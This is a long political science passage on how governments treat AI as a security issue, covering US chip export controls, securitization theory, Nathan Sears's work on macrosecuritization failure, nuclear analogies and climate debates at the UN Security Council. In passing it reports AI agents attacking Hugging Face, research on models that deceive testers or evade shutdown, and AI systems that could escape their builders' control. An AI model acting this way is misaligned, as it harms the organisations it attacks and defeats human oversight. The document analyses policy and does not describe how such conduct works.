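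Only the Trump administration clearly removed AI's danger to humanity from its security agenda, in January 2025. Twenty-two months later, it no longer denied that AI could go wrong, but it still refused to treat that danger as a reason for binding rules. It never desecuritized AI as a whole, because rivalry with China remained on its security agenda throughout. Britain changed what it said it was protecting from AI. France gave catastrophic risk a lower priority for its own summit, then raised it at the UN Security Council, informally within two months and at ministerial level after nineteen months.

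The incidents of 2026 did more than any speech to bring the warnings back. Whether the warnings will last is hard to predict, since that may depend on whether agents break into something else. After a year without a serious breach, the subject could drop off the agenda again, even if the systems were no easier to control.

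## Security through export controls and directives

Between the Bletchley and Paris summits, leaders moved from warning about AI to promoting it. During the same period, US Commerce Department officials kept revising the rules on which chips foreigners could buy to build it. The Copenhagen School sees such rules mainly as the result of a successful claim that survival is at stake. The Paris School, which is unrelated to the Paris summit, holds that the rules themselves can turn something into a security issue.

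### Security without a speech

Didier Bigo, the French political scientist most closely associated with the Paris School, studied police officers, border guards and intelligence analysts rather than presidents. In his account, these professionals make something a security issue by handling it as one, for example by adding names to a watch list, putting a new question on a visa form or connecting two databases. They also carry their authority from one target to the next. An agency that has earned trust by catching terrorists can use the same methods on migrants, so migration can become a security issue without a clear starting date.

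Bigo writes in *Foucault Studies* that this kind of suspicion produces growing "lists of persons of interest". openDemocracy's *Global preventive security and its unbearable lightness* compares the professionals to guilds that work across national borders.

Balzacq, Bigo and colleagues (2010) agree with Wæver that scholars should study how people make something a security issue, but think he pays too much attention to what leaders say. They also want to study the physical, technical and other conditions that make a security practice possible. For export controls on AI chips, one such condition is that a single company in Taiwan makes nearly all the best chips using American technology, which lets the United States control their export.

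Most cases fit both accounts, because politicians talk and officials act at the same time. But if Wæver is right, someone should claim that survival is at stake before officials receive unusual powers, and those powers should weaken once leaders drop the claim. If Bigo is right, officials should gradually extend the powers they already have, whatever leaders say. The Copenhagen School would struggle to explain a new control that nobody had argued for in public, and the Paris School would struggle to explain a president who reversed the officials' practice with one announcement.

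### Four years of chip rules

On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licenses to export the most advanced AI chips and equipment for making them to China. BIS cited China's military modernization, a reason it repeated in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023). According to the Government Accountability Office's *Export Controls* (2024), the chips have medical uses but can also help model nuclear explosions.

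Three weeks earlier, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had told a technology conference that the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in fields such as advanced chips. But he didn't say that the country's survival was at stake or ask for new powers. BIS already had those powers under a 2018 law, which lets it issue export rules without the public comment period that most American regulators must hold first.

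In October 2023, BIS extended the rules to less powerful chips and added license requirements for countries such as Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates, because Chinese buyers had been obtaining chips through third countries. Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls* (2023) describes continued American leadership in AI as the bureau's main concern by then. That aim is much broader than keeping chips away from the Chinese army, and BIS had adopted it within a year, during which ChatGPT was released.

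Later revisions included a 166-page set of corrections in March 2024, according to Mondaq's *China Semiconductor Export Regulations, Episode V* (2024). In December 2024, BIS placed export controls on high-bandwidth memory chips and made 140 additions to its Entity List, according to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*. The list names companies and other organizations that need a license to receive goods under American export control.

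The most ambitious export controls were in the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last week. ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* explains that the rule sorted countries into three tiers, with the easiest access to AI chips for close allies. It also required licenses to export the weights of some advanced models. In May 2025, days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. NBC Los Angeles' *Trump administration's next wave of China AI chip export rules* reported that the separate license requirements for China stayed in place.

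The administration had tightened those requirements in April 2025 to cover Nvidia's H20, a slower chip the company had designed for China under the earlier limits. In July it agreed to let sales resume. In December, Trump announced that "approved customers" in China could also buy the more powerful H200, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government (The American Conservative's *Trump to Lift Nvidia Chip Ban in China*).

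The present rules took effect on November 19, 2026, and deal mainly with rented computing power. Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips had been using them in data centers abroad. An exporter now needs a license if it knows that a data center anywhere in the world will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or about twenty other countries. The limit equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If the data center won't adequately identify its customers, BIS presumes the exporter knows that the data center will exceed the limit.

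Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates now need licenses too, with some exceptions. BIS formally withdrew the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

Since 2023, BIS had restricted exports of chips "for an entity" based in China. In the new rule, it said that this wording could already cover chips in other countries if a Chinese company was the main user renting them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks BIS for presenting a new restriction as one that had existed for years. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to say its rules did not cover providing computing power as a service. BIS had even supported a bill to extend its authority, but the bill has not become law.

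This is strong evidence for the Paris School, since officials expanded a security power by reinterpreting three words. The example is imperfect because members of Congress had openly argued for the same change and the House had passed the bill.

### One license, step by step

An American distributor that wanted to sell 10,000 H200 chips to a cloud company in Shanghai would apply for a license under the test BIS set out in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect that January.

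The distributor first has to show that the chip is eligible. BIS measures computing power as "total processing performance" and sets the limit at 21,000. The H200 scores about 16,000 and is also below the limit for memory bandwidth. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips exceed the limits, so BIS would start from a presumption of denial, meaning it expects to refuse.

The distributor then has to provide nine certifications, some of which protect American buyers. It must certify that the sale will not delay any American order, and that the total computing power of H200s exported to China and Macau will not exceed half that of the H200s received by customers in the United States.

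The distributor must also certify that the chips for the Shanghai company are not meant for military, intelligence or weapons use, and must describe the company's physical security and how it screens its own customers. The distributor has to list any remote users from China, Russia and six other places. If the company rents out the chips, it may not share the weights of models trained on them with users not listed in the application unless BIS agrees. An application without these certifications goes back to the presumption of denial.

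If the paperwork is complete, BIS and the reviewing agencies decide case by case. Under a 1995 executive order, the reviewing agencies are normally the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. If they disagree, a committee chaired by Commerce decides, and an agency that objects can appeal to more senior officials and eventually to the president. No score guarantees approval, so two similar applications could have different results.

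An independent laboratory in the United States has to test a sample of the chips before export. The chips come from Taiwan, so this requires a detour. The distributor can't avoid it by shipping directly to Shanghai, since case-by-case review is available only for exports from the United States. The detour also brings in money. Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified* (2026) explains that Trump put a 25% tariff on chips that enter the country on their way to foreign customers. He probably taxed the imports because the Constitution forbids taxing exports.

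BIS expected the change to bring in about 100 more applications a year and estimated that the standard form takes half an hour. The people involved only have to establish whether the chip, the buyer and the documents meet the conditions, without having to claim that the nation's survival is at stake.

### The 2024 memorandum

Biden's National Security Memorandum on AI, signed on October 24, 2024, set up similar routines for AI models. It made the AI Safety Institute the main point of contact for companies and gave it 180 days to try to test at least two advanced models before their release, with the developers' consent. The National Security Agency had to build a way to run classified tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks. The Department of Energy, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, had to do the same for nuclear and radiological dangers. Intelligence agencies had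 to pay more attention to foreign spying on American AI companies.

Most of the memorandum is public, but a classified annex covers subjects such as countering adversaries' use of AI. An accompanying framework barred agencies from certain uses of AI, such as removing humans from decisions to use nuclear weapons.

In January 2025, Trump revoked the executive order that had called for the memorandum and told his staff to review everything done under the order, but he did not revoke the memorandum itself at that point. The renamed safety institute also kept working on cyber, biological and chemical dangers, so much of the testing continued even though Trump had rejected Biden's whole approach to AI.

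### An intelligence chief takes over AI policy

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, which at first looks like a clear case of security professionals taking over a new field. Its head, Jay Clayton, had been director of national intelligence, the official in charge of all US intelligence agencies, since August 3. In *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (2026), DiMolfetta writes that Clayton will now lead broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy, an unusual job for an intelligence chief.

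Jay Clayton is a Wall Street lawyer who once ran the Securities and Exchange Commission and has no background in technology. According to ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026), he shares the leadership of the force with the Pentagon's technology chief, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the head of the government's personnel office. Trump told them to coordinate federal efforts to keep America ahead in AI, and to deal with consumers, companies and religious organizations.

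STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) reports that the group has 120 days to advise on risks, opportunities and the government's role, so its report is due around the start of February 2027. The group will also examine how companies report hacks and other AI incidents, and how the government could respond better under its existing authorities, but these tasks give it no new powers.

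Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI* cites a Washington Post report that intelligence agencies had been seeking a larger role in evaluating advanced models. This is better evidence for Bigo, who would expect it because agencies with expertise in one kind of danger often claim authority over new ones. But the president decided who got the job and announced it on social media.

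### Did the controls outlast the speeches?

People who doubt that the Paris summit changed much can point to US export controls as evidence that security practice continued while leaders talked about opportunity. Two months after the summit, the administration restricted exports of the H20 chip. When it dropped the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it also warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could violate American export controls.

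But the chip controls exist to keep the United States ahead of China, and American leaders never stopped describing China as a threat. Vance did so in the Paris speech itself. The Copenhagen School would therefore also expect the controls to continue.

Loss of control is a fairer test of whether security practices outlast the rhetoric behind them, because the Trump administration did stop talking about it. Trump ended Biden's reporting duty, which had covered models that might evade human control. Some testing survived, but it was mostly for cyberattacks and weapons, dangers that national security agencies already worked on. Practices seem most likely to outlast the rhetoric when an agency has its own use for them.

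### Were the controls for sale?

An opposing argument is that the controls became ordinary trade policy. A government that believes a chip threatens its survival shouldn't trade access to it for a better deal on something else. Yet in July 2025, Lutnick said of the H20, "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets", according to The Sun Malaysia's *Nvidia’s AI chip resumption to China tied to rare earths talks*. The magnets are made with rare earths, which American manufacturers buy from China.

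There were other signs of bargaining. In November 2025, shortly after Trump and Xi agreed on a trade truce, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) suspended for a year a rule that extended restrictions to companies at least half owned by restricted firms. BIS then added nobody to the Entity List for more than a year. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that BIS held off on listing several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and the memory chipmaker CXMT.

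The interagency committee that manages the Entity List can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. This procedure favors growth, as Bigo would predict, yet the list stopped growing. Trump's announcement about the H200 also became a formal rule within six weeks. Both developments weaken the Paris School's case more than the Copenhagen School's.

Trump's relaxation of the chip export controls was a partial desecuritization, since the government weighed the danger against other interests and set a price. His administration still kept the newest chips out of China and asked license applicants for more information than before. BIS also defended the H200 rule in the language of national security, calling it necessary to preserve the benefits of American leadership in AI. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* describes one way officials may have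 reconciled this argument with looser controls. If Chinese companies could buy an older American chip, China might be slower to develop its own.

In November 2026, the Trump administration moved from bargaining to stricter controls. A scandal over Nvidia's ties to Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, drew attention to a US investigation, opened in 2024, into whether Megaspeed had diverted chips to China. The company denied breaking the law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly complained that Commerce had not blacklisted it. According to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*, Trump suggested that Lutnick might have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China.

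BIS released the rule on rented computing power on November 16 and said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. A week later, BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List. It cited a "significant risk" that they were or might become involved in diverting chips to unauthorized users (*US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis*, 2026).

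Because the list, the license forms and the legal powers were already in place, a scandal and a quarrel between departments were enough, and no leader had to persuade the country that its survival was in danger. Bigo's account explains well how the controls spread from chips to memory and then to rented computing, and why they were still there when Trump wanted them again. It explains much less well how strict they were in a given month, which depended largely on Trump.

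### How routine work becomes secret

Much of the secrecy around AI comes from rules that officials already followed for other reasons. For example, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 generally keeps license applications confidential. This protects companies' business secrets, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treats similar buyers alike.

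In November 2026, Senator Maria Cantwell asked why the Commerce Department had not acted on a classified warning about Megaspeed that it had received in May (UA.News, *US tightens controls on AI technology exports*, 2026). Voters could not have asked this during those six months because they didn't know the warning existed.

The tests that the 2024 memorandum requested affect AI safety research more than the export rules do, since the rules generally don't cover published research. To find out whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, testers need to know what would help. American law classifies information about nuclear weapons design from the moment anyone produces it, so the best test questions and the most informative answers are usually secret.

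According to Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, which reports the model's safety tests, the Department of Energy's nuclear agency tested the company's models but shared only general results and guidance with Anthropic. Anthropic did not publish these, so other researchers couldn't repeat the tests or check them for mistakes. They had to trust the agency and Anthropic, which sells the models.

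Publishing everything would be worse, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a weapon could help someone build one. But a laboratory could avoid some of the secrecy by publishing how many questions it asked, who wrote them, how it scored the answers and whether the model did better than its predecessor, without revealing any of the questions.

Without such summaries, readers must rely on published research, which covers weapons much less than it covers models that deceive their testers or evade shutdown. Researchers can study those behaviors without a security clearance. Readers could easily conclude from the thin literature on weapons that the danger is small.

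Research on loss of control has so far mostly remained public, as the reports on the Hugging Face attack show. That could change if the Super Intelligence Force's review of incident reporting recommends that companies report such attacks to the intelligence agencies. Officials may then classify the reports simply because that is how they handle reports about hacking. The system would have to require, from the start, that a version without the sensitive details be published.

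## Does national rivalry crowd out the shared threat?

The United States and China refused to join the September 2026 call for binding AI safety rules. Nathan Sears tried to explain this kind of failure in his dissertation, which he defended at the University of Toronto in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT (Lecavalier and Stiles 2023). He argues that states seldom act together against dangers to humanity because the great powers fear one another more. Sears died in March 2023, so he never applied his theory to that year's warnings. Events since then are a fairer test of the theory than the cases he built it on.

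### Two claims on the same governments

Sears calls the problem *macrosecuritization failure*, which occurs when someone with a reasonable claim to be heard describes an issue as a threat to humanity's survival and proposes extraordinary action, but states don't do enough to reduce the danger. By this standard, securitization can fail even if the audience accepts the warning. The term also combines two different problems, since a government may do nothing because it doesn't believe the warning, or because it believes the warning but expects its rivals to cheat.

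The great powers are the audience that matters most, since no world government can act for humanity. In an earlier paper, Sears redefined a great power as a state whose own capabilities could destroy humanity. He compared eight leading states on nuclear war, climate change and AI, and only the United States, Russia and China qualified.

In Sears's dissertation, these governments hear two competing accounts of what they should protect. They may agree on joint action if humanity securitization prevails among them, but each puts its own power first if national securitization does. Sears thinks three variables determine which prevails.

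The first is the stability of the distribution of power. A state that expects a rival to overtake it has more reason to grab any advantage than one whose position is secure. The second is the power and interests of domestic securitizing actors, such as the scientists, generals and companies who tell a government what to fear. The third is what political leaders believe about the threat.

### Ten attempts, three case studies

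Sears names three case studies in the abstract of his dissertation, but Futerman, in *Against Aschenbrenner*, lists ten attempts to securitize a threat to humanity that Sears uses as examples. Futerman counts four as at least partly successful: those on the ozone hole, nuclear winter, nuclear proliferation and biological weapons. The other six concern international control of atomic energy, a ban on nuclear weapons, global warming, the climate emergency, biodiversity loss and AI.

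The three case studies are atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI from 2014. Applied to the historical record, the variables come out roughly like this:

| | Atomic energy | Biological weapons | AI, up to 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution of power | Unstable: the war had destroyed the old balance, and the American monopoly on the bomb was temporary | Fairly stable: the superpowers were close to nuclear parity | Unstable: China was catching up with the United States |
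| Domestic actors | Scientists who wanted international control lost to officials who wanted to keep the bomb | Scientists faced weak opposition | Defense officials and technology companies had better access than scientists who warned of extinction |
| Leaders' beliefs | Truman was half persuaded of the need for control, and Stalin wanted his own bomb | Nixon saw little military use in the weapons | Leaders saw AI mainly as a source of national power |
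| Result | No agreement | A treaty in 1972 | No agreed limits |

Humanity securitization gained ground at first in the atomic case. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe how, for a few years after 1944, powerful people seriously considered ideas that would normally have sounded naive. One was an international authority that would control uranium and monopolize all dangerous nuclear work. In June 1946, Bernard Baruch presented the American version to the United Nations as a choice "between the quick and the dead".

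Baruch had added two conditions. No state could veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet delegate wanted the bombs destroyed first. Neither government waited for the outcome of the talks. Stalin had ordered a crash program in August 1945, and the United States exploded two test bombs in the Pacific in July 1946.

Zaidi and Dafoe blame the Baruch Plan's failure on Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, too much secrecy and political maneuvering in Washington. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz (2025) reviews in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, think the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it would have made American dominance permanent. A proposal made in humanity's name can still favor the state that makes it. Chinese leaders would probably see Aschenbrenner's idea of offering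 China a deal once America is clearly ahead in much the same way.

All three variables were more favorable for biological weapons. Britain proposed in 1968 to negotiate over them separately from chemical weapons. The biologist Matthew Meselson, who knew Henry Kissinger from Harvard, warned the White House that germ weapons could give poor countries a cheap way to kill on a huge scale. Nixon already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack and didn't think he needed germ weapons. He gave up the American program in November 1969, over the objections of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. In April 1972 both superpowers signed a treaty whose preamble says they acted "for the sake of all mankind".

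In the memorial essay *Nathan Sears*, Haydn Belfield (2023) doubts that this was a success, because the Soviet Union cheated and built the largest biological weapons program in history. He has a point, especially under Sears's own definition, which requires states to do enough to reduce the danger. Belfield suggests limits on anti-ballistic missiles as a better example of great power agreement. But the two superpowers limited those defenses so that each could still destroy the other, which makes the agreement an odd example of successful humanity securitization. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, don't count any attempt to securitize nuclear weapons as a success.

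Warnings about the dangers of AI reached a wide audience in 2014, when Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. Governments soon became more interested in competing with each other. In 2017, China announced a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would rule the world. A year later Congress set up the NSCAI, which treated AI as a strategic contest with China.

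### What three cases can't separate

In each of the three cases, the three variables are either all favorable and there is an agreement, or all unfavorable and there is none. This fits Sears's theory, but it doesn't show which of the variables affected the outcome. Another factor that varied with them, such as how useful the technology was to the states that had it, could also explain the results.

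The superpowers discussed chemical and biological weapons together until Britain proposed separating them. Both issues involved the same rivals and leaders in the same years, and campaigners condemned both kinds of weapon in the name of humanity. Yet governments didn't sign a treaty banning chemical weapons until 1993. Their armies had large stockpiles of them and considered them more useful than biological weapons.

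How much there was to lose by giving up each weapon can explain this difference, but the distribution of power can't, because it was the same for both. Sears could reply that the generals' attachment to chemical weapons belongs under his second variable, the interests of domestic actors. That is fair, but then those interests may explain most of the outcome, and the language of national security may follow from them.

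### Lock-in

Sears explains why states fail to act when a danger is new. Matthew Rendall's *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (*European Journal of International Relations*, published online January 2026) builds on Sears to explain why states still fail to act on nuclear weapons after nearly everyone has accepted that the danger is real.

When the atomic bomb was new, people disagreed about whether it endangered humanity and whether the danger called for extraordinary measures. By the time they broadly agreed, governments had built alliances, armed forces and military plans around it, which made it hard to give up. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, in which people learn what harm a technology does only after it has become hard to control.

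Nuclear weapons also bring a benefit now. Many people think they make major wars less frequent, but would make a war far worse if deterrence ever failed. Suppose, for illustration, that deterrence has a 1% chance of failing in any year. A president who serves four years faces a risk of about 4%, which may seem tolerable. Over a century, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. Each government can accept a risk that seems reasonable and leave most of the expected harm to people who aren't born yet. In *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, Rendall calls deterrence a "front-loaded good" for this reason.

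Voters don't seem to make this calculation coldly. Rendall cites surveys in which many Americans and Russians thought nuclear war had a sizable chance of killing them, yet most didn't name it among their country's biggest problems. Researchers in the 1980s found that people saw nuclear war as a worry for the distant future that they could do nothing about.

Rendall's claim that catastrophe is certain in the long run holds only if the yearly risk doesn't keep shrinking. If the risk started at 1% and fell by a twentieth each year, the chance of a failure ever happening would be only about 18%. But he says that disaster is inevitable "if nothing is done", and a steady fall in risk would presumably require action.

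Rendall thinks AI could become locked in too, though he is less sure of this than about the bomb. He suspects that keeping AI under control may be a long and messy job and that a solution may not last, whereas many people see superintelligence as a danger that humanity passes through once and that ends if developers make it safe. He borrows Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's image of companies climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings more money, the top one kills everybody, and nobody knows how many rungs there are, so climbing one more will usually look like a good bet.

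There are already signs of dependence on AI. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, it used another AI model to defend itself. A government that fully accepted the danger of such agents might therefore want more AI, much as a government afraid of nuclear attack wants its own bombs. But AI systems that don't exist yet, such as superintelligence, are still easier to give up than the bomb, because no army or hospital depends on them.

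### Weapons as part of who a state is

Lewis-Jones has a different explanation for why nuclear states keep their weapons. He uses the concept of *ontological security*, a state's need for a stable identity, as distinct from physical safety. A government that has thought of itself for decades as a nuclear power and its allies' protector would lose part of that identity by disarming, so it may keep the weapons even though they put its own population at risk.

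The explanation is plausible but hard to test, because a government that keeps its weapons out of fear behaves in the same way. South Africa is the only country that has built nuclear weapons itself and then dismantled them all, which it did around 1990. This fits Lewis-Jones's explanation, since apartheid was ending and the country was about to become a different kind of state, but it fits the more ordinary explanation of fear equally well, because the Soviet threat in southern Africa was also disappearing.

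Identity would matter for AI if Americans came to see leadership in it as part of who they are as a nation. A safety agreement that left China level with the United States would then feel like a defeat, even if it made Americans safer. Trump's talk of dominance partly reflects this view of leadership.

Lewis-Jones doesn't think national security and humanity's security have to conflict. He expects states to protect humanity only if they come to see doing so as a way of protecting themselves. His view is close to the positive linkage that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells describe, and it suggests that the competition Sears sees between the two kinds of security is common but not inevitable.

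### How talk of a race could do the crowding out

Sears says that national securitization tends to win but says less, at least in summary, about how it changes a particular debate. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), by Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, offers a mechanism and separates three dangers that people often confuse.

The first danger comes from describing AI as a race, even if nobody is racing. Working out how AI could benefit everyone takes time and involves many people, including foreigners. Once a government thinks of AI as a race, it sees these discussions as delay and foreign researchers as opponents. The second danger comes from an actual race, in which developers cut corners on safety and rivals may fight. The third is that the winner could hold enormous power over everyone else. The first danger matters most for Sears's theory, because talk of a race can start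 a real one through the security dilemma.

The first danger has appeared in American politics since 2025. In March 2025, OpenAI told the White House that the AI race would effectively be over if Chinese developers could train on copyrighted material and American ones couldn't. That November, Trump demanded a single federal standard to replace state AI laws, saying that otherwise China would "easily catch us in the AI race". Copyright has little to do with human survival, but some of the state laws concerned AI safety. People probably use the argument about China so often because it works equally well against almost any rule.

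The rules might not have survived even without talk of China, because AI companies had commercial reasons to oppose them and would have found other arguments.

### The years after the dissertation

The first of Sears's variables has stayed unfavorable since 2022. Chinese open-weight models now perform close to the best American ones, so neither government can feel sure of its position.

In Sears's account, domestic actors with power over the government favored national securitization, and companies had strong reasons to join them. But by September 2026, the heads of some leading American AI companies were asking for slower development. They are still competing with China and with one another, but the people warning about AI now include some of those with the best access to the White House.

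Leaders' beliefs are harder to determine. In January 2025, Trump called a successful model from the Chinese company DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry. He has since gone from calling AI's danger to humanity a hoax to admitting some risk. Xi Jinping has been more consistent. In April 2025, he told the Communist Party's Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and in the same speech called for self-reliance in the technology. Chinese leaders have evidently talked about both the rival and the shared danger, so talk of one doesn't always crowd out talk of the other.

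Policy looks more like what Sears expected. The two governments have agreed on little beyond a channel for discussing AI incidents and an understanding that humans should take part in military decisions made with AI. Neither has accepted a limit on the systems it builds.

Other countries' behavior helps to show whether rivalry crowds out the shared threat. Brazil and Albania weren't racing to build superintelligence in 2023, but they too were skeptical of the warnings at the Security Council. A securitizing move can fail simply because people aren't convinced. After the incidents of 2026, however, many governments moved toward binding rules, while the two main competitors, the United States and China, held back. They had all heard about the same attacks, so rivalry is a reasonable explanation for the difference. But the United States and China also have the most valuable AI industries and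 would lose the most from strict limits, which could also explain it.

Trump's speech to the General Assembly that September fits the theory less well, because he claimed a big lead over China and still rejected international control. If fear of falling behind were the main obstacle, a leader who felt so far ahead should have been more willing to slow down. Trump may want supremacy for its own sake, or he may just not believe in the danger. Only the first would be a case of rivalry crowding out a shared threat.

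### Is the bomb a good guide?

Most of this debate relies on nuclear history, and Hatz lists the reasons to be careful with it. Nuclear weapons are one kind of military technology, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy. Private companies build AI, inspectors would find it harder to detect, and experts disagree more about how dangerous it is. After reviewing 43 works that compare the two, Hatz still finds the comparison useful. We can learn even from a policy that worked for nuclear weapons but wouldn't work for AI, and remembering that statesmen once discussed international ownership of uranium makes bold proposals for AI easier to take seriously.

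AI also differs from nuclear weapons in a way that matters for Sears's theory. A bomb does not escape its owner's control, so in 1946 the American government had little to fear from its own arsenal compared with a Soviet one. An AI system that escaped could first harm the country that built it. Even a purely self-interested government would therefore have a reason for restraint that Truman and Stalin lacked, provided it believed warnings of this danger.

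Boudreaux and colleagues draw a similar lesson from the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. As Hatz summarizes their account, the superpowers could agree once each was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, without either having to put humanity first. The equivalent for AI would be a shared idea of what a stable situation looks like, which the United States and China don't have yet.

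### Which came first?

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh worry that talk of a race can start one, and Futerman criticizes Aschenbrenner on the same grounds. But the rivalry may come first, with governments that already distrust each other describing any new technology as part of their contest. In that case, changing the language would make little difference.

The order of events mostly favors the second view, since in both the nuclear and AI cases the new technology was added to an existing rivalry. Stalin began his crash atomic bomb program ten months before Baruch spoke. The United States put tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018 and restricted sales to Huawei in 2019, several years before ChatGPT made AI a subject for presidents.

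But language can affect how far a race goes. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on the claim that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. By September 1961, American intelligence had concluded that the Soviets had 10 to 25 launchers for them. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Kennedy's government had other reasons for choosing so many, including pressure from an air force that wanted many more. But the number would have been harder to justify to a public that had never heard of a missile gap.

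## Lessons from climate change and pandemics

States should find it easier to accept climate change and disease as threats to everyone than nuclear weapons or AI, because governments want those technologies for themselves, while hardly anyone wants a hotter planet or an epidemic. Since 2000, several governments have asked the UN Security Council to treat climate change and disease as shared threats. The Council has been much more willing to do so for disease than for climate change.

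### Climate change at the Security Council

Britain made the first attempt to have the UN Security Council treat climate change as a security issue in April 2007. Its foreign secretary, Margaret Beckett, chaired the Council's first debate on the subject and warned of mass migration and competition for food, water and energy. She said the issue concerned "our collective security" rather than narrow national security, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Holds First-Ever Debate on Impact of Climate Change* (2007).

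China argued that the UN Security Council had no expertise in climate change, which it considered mainly a question of development. Pakistan, speaking for the developing countries in the Group of 77, accused the Council of taking over work that belonged to the General Assembly, where every state has a vote. But Papua New Guinea, speaking for the Pacific islands, said warming threatened them as much as guns and bombs threatened large nations. The Pacific islands accepted the securitizing move most readily, but they had almost no power over the Council's decision.

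The Council took four more years to agree on a statement, which said only that climate change might "in the long run" aggravate existing threats to peace. According to The Wire, Germany drafted a resolution in 2020 but never put it to a vote, because China, Russia and the United States opposed it.

In December 2021, Ireland and Niger tried again with a draft Security Council resolution asking the UN Secretary-General to make climate-related security risks a central part of the organization's work on preventing conflict. The draft contained no emission cuts and no new powers for the Council, and SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, considers its main purpose symbolic. At least 113 states co-sponsored it. Twelve of the Council's 15 members voted in favor, India voted against, and China abstained, but Russia vetoed it.

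The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Integrating Climate-Related Security Risk* records objections to the draft resolution. Russia's ambassador said it would distract from the real causes of conflict in particular countries. India's ambassador objected to moving climate policy to a body that neither works by consensus nor reflects the interests of developing countries. He also said that rich countries owed poorer ones $1 trillion in climate finance and were trying to evade their responsibilities. China's ambassador warned against the "securitization of climate issues" and thought it would give rich countries a new excuse. Brazil's ambassador gave a similar warning about AI two years later.

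None of the three denied that climate change was serious. India and China mostly objected to who would decide and who would pay. Kenya's ambassador, who voted for the draft, similarly complained that some of its strongest supporters had just backed a retreat from rich countries' commitments at the climate conference in Glasgow.

Russia, China and India were willing to discuss particular places. Security Council Report (2022) notes that Russia, with support from China and India, had circulated an alternative statement about Africa's Sahel region. Climate change also entered the Council's routine work without a general resolution. Kyed and Chambers (2026), in *Climate, Peace and Security in the UN Security Council*, count 11 UN missions that now take it into account. The Paris School would expect roughly this, since the practice spread even though the formal securitizing move had failed.

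It is vulnerable, though. The United States voted for the 2021 draft resolution, but in November 2025 its representative told the Security Council that the UN should go "back to basics", according to the United Nations' *Highlighting Rapidly Growing Links between Climate and Conflict*.

### When security arguments changed policy

The Council's debates provide little evidence of what happened inside countries. In *Klimakämpfe*, von Lucke, Diez and Wellmann (2016) compared the United States, Germany, Mexico and Turkey between 1990 and 2014. They analyzed 574 parliamentary debates and interviewed an average of 20 to 25 people per country. They counted a securitization as successful if it made people accept policies they would otherwise have rejected, which is an easier test to meet than the Copenhagen School's requirement of extraordinary measures.

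| | Who made the argument | Main referent object | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Defense think tanks | The state | Military planning for a warmer climate, but no general climate law |
| Germany | Scientists, churches, aid and environmental groups | Vulnerable people | Emission cuts, development aid and climate diplomacy |
| Mexico | The British embassy, international groups and some legislators | Vulnerable people | Some influence on the 2012 climate law |
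| Turkey | Mostly foreign governments and organizations | The state, through water shortages | Almost nothing |

The American think tanks wanted to persuade conservatives, who distrusted environmentalists but respected the armed forces. Groups such as Greenpeace informally agreed to stay in the background so that the security argument would not look partisan. The argument persuaded the security agencies. The Navy set up a climate task force and the CIA opened a climate center. But every bill for a general climate law that used the security argument failed in Congress. A navy can protect its bases from rising seas even if emissions don't fall, so the argument produced more preparation for the effects of warming than action against its causes.

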